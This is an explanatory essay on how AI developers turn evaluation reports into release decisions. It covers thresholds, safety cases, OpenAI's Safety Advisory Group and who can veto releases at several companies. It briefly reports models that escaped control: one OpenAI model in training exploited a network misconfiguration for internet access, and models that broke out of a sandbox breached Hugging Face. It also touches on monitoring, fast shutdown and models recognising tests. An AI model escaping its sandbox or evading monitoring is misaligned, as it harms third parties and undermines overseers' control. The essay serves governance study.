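# Evaluation Reports and Human Authority over AI Model Releases

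## What a release decision involves and what an evaluation report can settle

A release decision is a company's choice about who may use a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, for what purposes and under which restrictions. The company first tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for weaknesses in its safeguards. Staff gather the results in an evaluation report, which may be a document or a dashboard. The report goes to reviewers and to the decider, the named person or body with authority to approve, restrict, delay or refuse the release. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

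An evaluation report can only partly settle a release decision. Test results show how a model behaved under certain conditions, but someone still has to judge whether they justify a release that will have consequences for people. A report is misleading if it hides that judgement, for instance by ending with a score that looks like permission to release.

### From training to general release

A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model picks up patterns in the examples. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Testers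 therefore work with snapshots, which are fixed versions of the model, and the snapshot in an evaluation report may not be the one that customers receive. Developers also build the model into a system with a chat window, web access, filters and other software, and a result for the model alone may not hold for the whole system.

A model must pass several release gates between training and public release. A release gate is a point at which a model needs someone's approval to move to wider use. OpenAI's policy statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. External deployment can come in two steps, limited access and then general release.

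In the research stage, OpenAI's staff train and test models inside sandboxes, closed computing environments without a live internet connection. The gate out of research leads to internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The model's reach grows a great deal at this gate, even though no customer is involved yet. Employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the OpenAI policy. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. At least one large developer has since documented some. The *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,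 issued in August 2026 has a section on its review before internal deployment.

Withholding a model from release does not remove all the risk. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model still in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Passing the next gate gives a limited group access to the model, such as selected customers or outside testers, and passing the last gives the public access. Most developers that sell access keep the model on their own computers and let people use it through a website or a programming interface, so they can still tighten a filter or close an account. A developer that instead publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to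 meet its safety standards. That same autumn, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The terms of a safety assessment

A safety evaluation tests whether a model does something harmful or could help a person do it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people achieve with those outputs. A set of virology questions tests outputs, while an uplift study compares participants who attempt a task with the model to others who attempt it without. Researchers can't stage a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so even an uplift study measures a proxy, such as planning time, which can be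 a poor one. In one study of attack planning that CSET describes, participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI may not deploy a model at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk.

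A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or restricting who has access. One example is a filter that blocks questions about growing a dangerous pathogen. Some people will disguise their questions well enough to get past the filter. The chance and severity of the harm they could then do is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Whoever decides on a release accepts or refuses this residual risk. It depends on the safeguards as well as the model's abilities, so a modest ability behind weak safeguards may carry more residual risk than a dangerous ability behind strong ones.

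Readers can find all this in two kinds of document. The first is the system card, a public document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads), false statements, mental health conversations and whether the models obey restrictions. Even a long and careful system card can leave readers to work out what the results mean as a whole.

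A safety case combines evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's August report has much of this form. Its numbered claims include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) is low. The report then lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

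Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for much longer than AI developers, and the method may not transfer well to AI. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the same rigour is hard to reach for AI, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that because a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

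### Findings, determinations and decisions

The invented but ordinary sentence "The model passed its cyber evaluation and is safe to release" combines three statements that need different evidence and different authors.

A finding is the result of a test under stated conditions. "With two hours and a standard set of tools, the model broke into 3 of 40 practice networks" is a finding. Another team could check it by repeating the test.

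A determination is a judgement, drawn from several findings, about whether a model has reached a threshold or whether a safeguard is adequate. "The model has not reached the High threshold for cybersecurity" is an example. Two competent reviewers could read the same findings and disagree, because they have to judge how well practice networks resemble real ones and how much better the model might do if the testers put in more effort.

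A release decision is the choice to approve, restrict, delay or refuse a model's release. It commits the company to a course of action, and someone has to answer for it.

A determination about a capability threshold often records what the evidence failed to rule out. Bengio and colleagues report a common pattern in 2025, when several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes how Anthropic assessed that model in July 2026 largely by comparing it with earlier ones. Where earlier models counted as past a threshold, so did Opus 5. Where the stronger Mythos model had not crossed one, Anthropic judged Opus 5 roughly similar in ability and therefore also short of it. The tests of autonomy no longer helped because scores had reached the top of the scale, and thezvi complains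 that the company was "going on vibes". That is a critic's phrase, but the comparison did require judgement beyond the test scores.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that evidence, determination and decision are separate. The company had preliminary evidence about the model's cyber abilities, and on 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra *may* have reached the Critical level. It then had to decide how to respond. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments, while some training and evaluation already met the new standards. Another company could have made the same determination and stopped all work on the model, or paused less of it.

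### One finding, two deployments

People want a score to decide releases because a fixed cut-off is quick, treats every model alike, and holds when commercial pressure mounts. That protection against commercial pressure is at stake in the dispute over binding rules that followed Anthropic's move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, described in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

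A small calculation shows what the cut-off leaves out. Suppose testers send a model many relevant requests, meaning those in the area of risk under study, and it gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100. The company's rules, written in advance, count refusal training as adequate if the rate is no higher than 1 in 50. The finding is a rate of 1 in 100, and the determination is that the safeguard is adequate. The decider then receives two proposals. A pilot with a few partner organisations would bring 200 relevant requests a day, and a public interface would bring 100,000.

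- Pilot: 200 × 1/100 = 2 harmful answers a day, or 60 in 30 days.
- Public interface: 100,000 × 1/100 = 1,000 harmful answers a day, or 30,000 in 30 days.

Staff could read every relevant exchange in the pilot and contact the user when something went wrong, but they could not do this for the public interface. A decision-maker could therefore reasonably approve the pilot and refuse the public release based on the same findings in the report.

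Whether a daily count is acceptable also depends on what counts as a "harmful answer". A company might tolerate 1,000 insults a day in a service that many people find useful, but even 2 answers a day that each give a working step towards a nerve agent are too many. The calculation is also valid only if the rate is the same in both settings, which is doubtful because a public interface attracts people who work hard to get round refusals. And the rate of 1 in 100 is an estimate with a margin of error.

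Even if the rule includes volume, someone has to decide how much risk to accept. With a limit of 10 harmful answers a day, the pilot passes and the public interface fails. The decider seems to have nothing left to do, but only because whoever chose 10 has already made that decision. Making it earlier may be a good idea.

Older industries work this way. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The Federal Aviation Administration, a public authority, sets that figure rather than leaving it to each company. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. People must still argue the case for risks in the wide range between.

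AI developers mostly have nothing equivalent. Their capability thresholds use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk and often leave out context, such as who the likely attackers are. A finding that a model is "below the High threshold" therefore doesn't include an estimate of how many people its release might hurt.

A report can still establish what a model did in a test and rule out some options. Bengio and colleagues tabulate company rules under which Meta does not release a model at its "High" risk level, while Microsoft allows deployment at "Low" or "Medium" if the model meets further requirements. An unfavourable determination can forbid a release under a company's own rules, but a favourable one only makes the release permissible, so somebody still has to want the release and justify it.

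### What accepting a risk involves

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can never reduce risk to exactly zero, and that the size of the risk depends heavily on choices about how to build and govern AI. If he is right, every release accepts some risk, and whoever decides on it has to say why that risk is worth accepting. Safety tests measure none of the main considerations in that judgment.

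The expected benefit is one consideration in a release decision. Some developers' frameworks assess benefits alongside risks, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty and does not handle hard-to-quantify harms well. They mention a possible substitute, robust decision making, which climate planners use to test each option against many plausible futures. Its suitability for advanced AI remains largely untested.

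Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what else the company could do. Safety engineers hold that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". By that principle, two harmful answers a day may be acceptable if no practicable measure would reduce the number, but hard to defend if a week's work on a filter would halve it. Developers also consider marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that of the tools people can already use. The comparison is fair within limits, but companies choose different baselines, including their competitors' latest models. If each release is only slightly riskier than the last, total risk can rise substantially without any single release looking unreasonable.

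The decision also depends on whether the company can reverse it. The company can end a pilot in an afternoon, but it cannot recall published weights, and withdrawing a hosted model does not remove instructions that users have already copied. The same residual risk is easier to accept when the company would notice the harm early and could stop it.

Finally, a release may earn the developer revenue while harming people who never agreed to the risk. Participants in a pilot can agree to its terms, but if an attacker uses a model to break into a computer network, the network's owner has agreed to nothing and may never have used the product. Some researchers have proposed that companies seek public input or consult panels of affected groups when setting their criteria. For now, the developer usually weighs the benefits against the risks itself, and Bengio and colleagues find no established way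 to validate, before release, its decision to accept a risk.

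## Settling who recommends, who decides and who can stop a release

Before any test results arrive, a company should settle who will accept or refuse the residual risk of a release. Suppose a launch is due on Thursday, and on Monday the cyber tests come back worse than hoped. The head of product wants to launch, the head of safety wants to wait, and each thinks the decision falls within their own area. Since everyone knows their positions, choosing the decider at that point would largely determine whether the launch goes ahead.

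### The roles to assign

The people who run the tests and write the evaluation report shouldn't lose money or standing over an unwelcome result, so a team whose bonus depends on the launch date is a poor choice. Other people then challenge the evidence, asking, for example, whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities or whether the tests resemble the planned use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from those who decide on it. This helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

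A group can work well for turning the findings into a recommendation, because judging a biology result and judging a computer security result take different expertise. One named person should then decide whether to release the model, because if a committee approves a release that goes wrong, each member can blame the others. A company that prefers a committee should at least record how each member voted.

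A veto is narrower than the power to decide, because its holder can stop a release but can't order one. A company might let its head of security veto any release that leaves the model's weights poorly protected, and give the chief executive all other release decisions. The head of security would then judge only whether the weights are protected well enough, without having to meet a sales target.

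An overseer, often a committee of the board, checks that the others did their jobs and may be able to reverse the decision. Reversal is a weak substitute for a veto, because a board that meets a week after the company has published a model's weights cannot undo the release.

The company also needs someone to stand in when the decider is absent or has a conflict of interest. Most senior executives own shares in their company, so a rule that disqualified anyone with a financial interest might leave nobody to decide. A workable rule disqualifies only people with more direct conflicts, such as a bonus tied to the launch. Anthropic has had such a rule for one narrow case. Staff could report breaches of its safety policy to the officer who administers it, but the company promised a separate route to board members for reports about that officer's own conduct.

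The absence of someone with the authority to stop a model matters most when the model is already running. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating 3 minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this speed helps only if someone on duty has the authority to give the order.

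### OpenAI's chain of review

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks, staff run a set of automated tests on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the residual risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel.

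The SAG first considers the model's abilities. It either determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. It then considers the safeguards. If it is confident in them, it recommends deployment. Otherwise it asks for further tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests stronger ones or a more limited release.

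The SAG sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

Several details limit the SAG as a check on leadership. Leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, since OpenAI specifies that the SAG cannot "filibuster". And the group is supposed to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. However, the company documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results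 and recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information. A chief executive who ignored a warning would find it hard to hide the warning from staff.

The power to designate someone else to decide covers a chief executive's absence. It helps less with a conflict of interest, because the conflicted chief executive chooses the stand-in. OpenAI's description of its decision-making includes no rule for when the chief executive should step aside.

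OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, added some detail in May 2026. When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it writes a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the European Union, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee these risks. Of the two documents, only the 2025 policy covers who approves a deployment. OpenAI (2026) called that policy "the foundation" of its approach when it published the framework.

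OpenAI has been changing its safety arrangements since August. It dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. If the summary is right, several teams now produce the evidence that one team used to be responsible for, and it may be harder to say who should answer for a missing test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its whole safety policy because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

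OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing thresholds in September. It was also working on a further framework for decisions during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training. That requirement would apply well before anyone proposes a release.

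In November, OpenAI described safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. It wrote that its determinations at these stages "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and that the Safety and Security Committee, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees them. Under the 2025 policy, the SAG reviews every deployment in scope. OpenAI should clarify whether the softer wording only reflects the wider range of decisions, since the November statement also covers research, or means that some models now reach the public without the SAG's review.

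The SAG does make the final decision when staff disagree about whether to publish an incident in which a model misbehaved, 日本時事新聞 reports. It therefore has more formal power over disclosing such incidents than over releasing models.

### Whether leadership should be able to override its advisers

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's scorecard of AI companies, recommended that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the SAG. The chief executive answers for revenue as well as safety, so an adviser whom the chief executive can ignore offers little protection when the two conflict. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim, but a binding recommendation is meant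 to withstand that kind of pressure.

Removing the override might achieve less than expected, though. Leadership would still appoint the SAG every year, so the pressure that now falls on the decision would shift to the appointments. Ending the override would also give the SAG the real decision on safety while the chief executive kept signing the approvals, so each could blame the other after an accident.

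OpenAI's rules let leadership disagree with the SAG's recommendation and also decide without one. A reformer could treat these two powers differently. The company would lose little by abolishing the power to decide without a recommendation. It could require a written recommendation before every release and set the SAG a deadline, which would deal with the worry about filibusters. The 2025 policy already allows for a fast-track review when a severe risk develops quickly. The power to disagree is harder to give up, but the board could require the chief executive to bring it any disagreement before the release.

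### What the other developers have published

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Safety frameworks are published policies that describe how a company handles severe risks. Stelling and colleagues first published the study in December 2025 and have since revised it.

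The median score was 20% on governance, which covers who decides, who challenges and who audits. Anthropic scored highest, at 49%. A company that copied the best governance practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%, so most of what is missing already exists at some other developer, at least on paper, and some of it, such as appointing a risk officer, requires no new science.

The study's most relevant finding for a release gate is that the frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. This is slightly at odds with the 75% score that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, received for their protocols on whether to go ahead with a model. The study found that these companies state who decides and on what basis. Most likely, they say in general terms that senior leaders decide, but are much vaguer about who could stop them.

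The table shows the arrangements at six large developers. The OpenAI row is based on the company's own documents. The other rows are based on Stelling and colleagues' reading of the developers' frameworks, mostly the 2025 versions. "Not specified" means that they found no clear public statement of the role, though the company may still have an internal arrangement.

| Developer | Who recommends or challenges | Who decides | Who can veto, reverse or oversee | Governance score |
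|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board may reverse; its Safety and Security Committee oversees | 35% |
| Anthropic (before version 3 of its policy) | Staff and outsiders give feedback; no standing advisory committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports; veto not specified | 49% |
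| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not specified by name | Not specified | 12% |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines; outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | Not specified | 15% |
| Microsoft | Not specified; the duties of its Chief Responsible AI Officer are unclear | Designated senior executives | Internal audit; veto not specified | 25% |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified clearly | Not specified | 16% |

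Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and oversaw the policy that governed them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. An officer who does both is partly checking their own work. Before going ahead with a deployment, Anthropic sent its decision, the safeguards report and the feedback to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board. This gave the Trust's members a chance to object, though Stelling and colleagues mention no power to block a release. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3 in February 2026, so the roles may have changed.

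Google DeepMind's published account has become less specific. In version 2 of its framework, the company named three internal councils joined by "and/or", which left some doubt about which would act in a given case. In version 3, it replaced them with the "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer tell which body to ask about a decision.

Two developers outside this group have clearer arrangements on paper. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board for advanced AI made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. None of these is a sales role. At Naver, in South Korea, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI's board can only step in to correct one. Stelling and colleagues caution that developers of less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious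 promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The same caution applies to the whole study, since it scores what companies have written down. A company may ignore an excellent framework, or have a strict chief executive despite a weak one. But before a release, someone who wants to know who could stop it has only the written framework to go on.

### Binding rules or judgement

A company that names a decider must also settle how much freedom that person has. It can write a rule in advance that determines the decision, or it can ask the decider to weigh the evidence when it comes in. Anthropic moved from a rule towards judgement in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead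 over a competitor.

The old policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and to press the US government to regulate.

People who favour binding rules argue that a company can think about a pause more calmly when it writes the rule, with no launch at stake. By the time the rule applies, a competitor may have just released a better model, and anyone with discretion will hear many good arguments for going ahead. Outsiders can also check a firm rule, because a journalist or regulator can ask whether the stated condition arose and whether the company paused. Nobody can check a promise that a company "may consider" pausing, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use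 such language. Between February and August 2025, for instance, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a good example for supporters of rules. OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during an internal cyber test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in remarks quoted by Constantin that the company was not running its monitoring on the main model involved because it had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, so a team with a deadline will be tempted to skip it if the rules allow that.

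Even the new monitoring rule depends on judgement, because someone has to estimate whether a model has reached Sol's level. If staff underestimate the next model in the same way, they will judge it to be below that level and won't apply the rule.

The main argument for discretion is that the people who write a rule can't foresee all the evidence. By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, scores on its autonomy tests had reached the top of the scale, so a rule based on those scores would have been no help to the decider. A rigid rule can also distort the assessment. If crossing a threshold automatically halts a project that employs hundreds of people, those who interpret the tests have a strong reason to find that the model falls just below it. With a more flexible response, they can admit that they aren't sure.

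The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has noted that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. If a careful developer stops alone, it may leave the most advanced models to careless developers. But every developer can reason this way, and if each sets its safeguards according to what the others do, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all.

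Events later in 2026 gave both sides some support. That autumn, months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, which shows that a company with discretion can still choose to stop. But outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy, and if Anthropic had kept releasing models, nobody could have accused it of breaking its word.

It is also doubtful that a company can bind itself at all. Anthropic's pledge stayed in force only until the company removed it. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides and can therefore rewrite the framework that restrains it. Such a pledge mainly lets outsiders see when a company backs away from it, which has some value if the company explains why. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons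 for its change and fault xAI and Google DeepMind for weakening commitments without clear justification.

A company therefore does better to commit to procedures than to outcomes. It can promise that no release will go ahead without a written recommendation, that a decider who departs from the recommendation will give written reasons, and that the board will see those reasons first. Outsiders or auditors can check each promise, and keeping them doesn't depend on having predicted the test results. OpenAI has a rule of roughly this type for lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must confirm rigorously that the competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. The decider still has to use judgement, but OpenAI must acknowledge the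 change publicly.

Procedural rules have limits, because a determined chief executive can write reasons for any decision. For a few outcomes that almost nobody would defend, such as publishing the weights of a model that reliably helps with biological weapons, a flat prohibition is simpler and rules out little of value.

### Signs of a nominal decider

A company can assign every role and still have someone other than the named decider make the decision. The easiest sign to spot is that the decider had too little time. If a 200-page evaluation report reaches the chief executive at six in the evening and the launch is at nine the next morning, whoever wrote the summary has in practice made the decision. A reviewer can use the dates on past reports to work out how long deciders had with them, and can check deciders' emails for any questions they sent back.

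It is harder to see when a decider lacks the power to refuse, because most policies grant that power in theory. Once the marketing team has announced a date and a large customer has signed a contract, the decider can't refuse without embarrassing the whole company. It is also a bad sign if approval takes one signature but refusal takes a written defence to the board. A history with no refusals or delays is ambiguous, since careful teams may fix problems before they ask for approval. A better test is whether the decider can name a result that would have stopped the last release. If they can't, they probably weren't in a position to stop it.

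The last sign is approval by default. In some release processes, silence counts as approval, or the model goes out at a set hour unless somebody objects. If the decider is ill that week, the model goes out even though nobody has accepted the risk.

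## Fixing the question and the criteria, and listing what was not tested

Once a company has named a decider, it has to tell that person exactly what the decision is. "Is the new model safe?" is too vague, because the answer depends on who will use the model and what they can connect it to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that their systems are safe enough, notes that there are many types and degrees of deployment.

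### Writing the decision question

Take a fictional company that has built a coding assistant. A usable question would be:

> May programmers at 40 business customers use snapshot 14 of the assistant for 90 days, if it has access to their code, a terminal in a closed container and the web, and runs behind our malware filter with a monitor on every session?

The terminal lets the assistant run commands, and the container isolates those commands from the rest of the customer's computers. Changing any of these details could change the answer. Snapshot 15 may behave differently from snapshot 14, and web access exposes the assistant to hostile instructions on web pages. The question should also include the filter and the monitor, because if the company later switches off the filter, it is running a release that nobody approved.

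*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary around the things they are responsible for. If they draw it too tightly, nobody addresses the risks left outside, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. For the coding assistant, the container and monitor fall inside the boundary and the customer's office network falls outside. Software that the assistant downloads is harder to place because the company doesn't write it. But the company does decide whether the assistant may install it, so that permission belongs inside.

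Engineers also usually assess a system under stated operating conditions and for its intended use, leaving out people who attack or abuse it. An AI developer can state the conditions and intended use too, but it can't leave out attackers and abusers, since much of the worry is about deliberate misuse. The company should note alongside the question which hostile users it has in mind. If the customers are 40 businesses, these might be a disgruntled employee and a thief with a stolen password.

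The approval has a time limit because the reasons for it can go out of date. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. The framework also lists events that could undermine the company's earlier reasoning, such as further post-training or a serious incident. The time limit also guards against approval by default, because customers lose access to the assistant if everyone forgets about it.

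### Breaking the question into claims

One test can't answer a question with this many parts. The company has to split it into smaller claims that evidence could support or refute, as engineers do when they build a safety case. Here are four claims for the coding assistant, with invented numbers.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives unskilled attackers little help with malware | Novices with the assistant do no better than novices with a search engine | Several novices produce working malware that they could not produce alone |
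| Hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page do not make it leak passwords | No leaks in 500 attempts by skilled attackers | More than 2 leaks in 500 attempts |
| It asks before doing anything the user has not authorised | It asks every time in 300 tasks that offer a tempting short cut | It deletes or sends something without asking |
| Staff would stop a serious failure within 10 minutes | Staff succeed in at least 19 of 20 unannounced drills | Staff fail in 2 or more drills |

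One or two leaked passwords would neither support nor defeat the second claim, so reviewers would have to look at how the leaks happened.

Evidence also needs an argument connecting it to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published outline for using evidence alone to support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Suppose the 500 attempts on the coding assistant all used the same ten tricks and all failed. Those failures support the claim about passwords only if real attackers use similar tricks and customers' files resemble the test files. The safety case should state these assumptions so that reviewers can challenge them.

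Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers tend to argue for a model's safety only after they have finished it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not just because it passed its flight tests. In established industries, work on the safety case starts with development and continues until the system is retired. A safety case written in the week before launch is likely to become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a conclusion without scrutiny.

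In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed starting review earlier, at the training stage, and published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers would review each safety case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected training would pause automatically.

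In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that the guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has gone badly and explain how it happened. A company could hold one before a release too, to find out with little effort what might undermine each claim.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express reported. Some of the evidence would still be useful at a release gate. OpenAI recommends storing tamper-proof transcripts of what its agents do, and using snapshots from the training run to attack the sandbox and find holes in it. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. thezvi thinks fully following the guidelines would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently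 advanced model.

Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection to writing safety cases from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who worries that they have bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is the purpose of a safety case. That is true of a good one, but people who have to argue for a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it. Writing down in advance what would defeat each claim gives them a reason to look for contrary evidence as well.

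### Criteria that work in one direction

The company should set its criteria before testing, so that nobody chooses them to fit the results. If the assistant then leaks a password in 4 of 500 attempts and the written limit is 2, anyone who still wants to launch has to argue openly for an exception.

Under the criteria, a bad result may also block a release automatically, but a good result should only remove an objection. For example, 3 leaked passwords would stop the release until engineers fixed the fault and tested the assistant again. Finding no leaks would remove the objection that hidden instructions could be used to steal passwords, but the assistant might still help people write malware.

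OpenAI's framework fits this rule, although the company doesn't describe it that way. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved", which leaves OpenAI free to refuse a model with excellent test results.

The rule has a drawback, since a decider might have good reason to think a bad result is misleading. In that case, the company can let the decider order a better test, but shouldn't let them ignore the result.

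### What an indicator test can rule out

Many capability thresholds describe abilities that nobody can test directly. For example, OpenAI's top tier for cyber risk includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Testers therefore use an indicator test, such as a set of practice networks, and choose a cutoff score in advance. A model that scores above the cutoff may have reached the threshold.

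OpenAI explains that some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them hasn't necessarily reached it. "Passing" is confusing here because it means succeeding at something dangerous, so it is clearer to say that a model scored above or below the line.

The practice tasks are usually easier than the real ones. A model that can't break into a practice network probably can't break into a bank, but one that succeeds in practice might still fail at the bank. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have reached the threshold. A model that has reached it scores above the line 95% of the time, and a model that hasn't does so 40% of the time.

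- Above the line: 19 models at the threshold and 32 short of it, so 19 of 51, or 37%, are at the threshold.
- Below the line: 1 model at the threshold and 48 short of it, so 1 of 49, or 2%, is at the threshold.

A low score cuts the chance that a model has reached the threshold from 20% to 2%. A high score raises it to 37%, so the model has still probably not reached the threshold. The company should therefore respond to a high score by delaying the release while it investigates further. OpenAI investigates through attacks by human experts, consultations and costly outside evaluations, and then makes an overall judgement.

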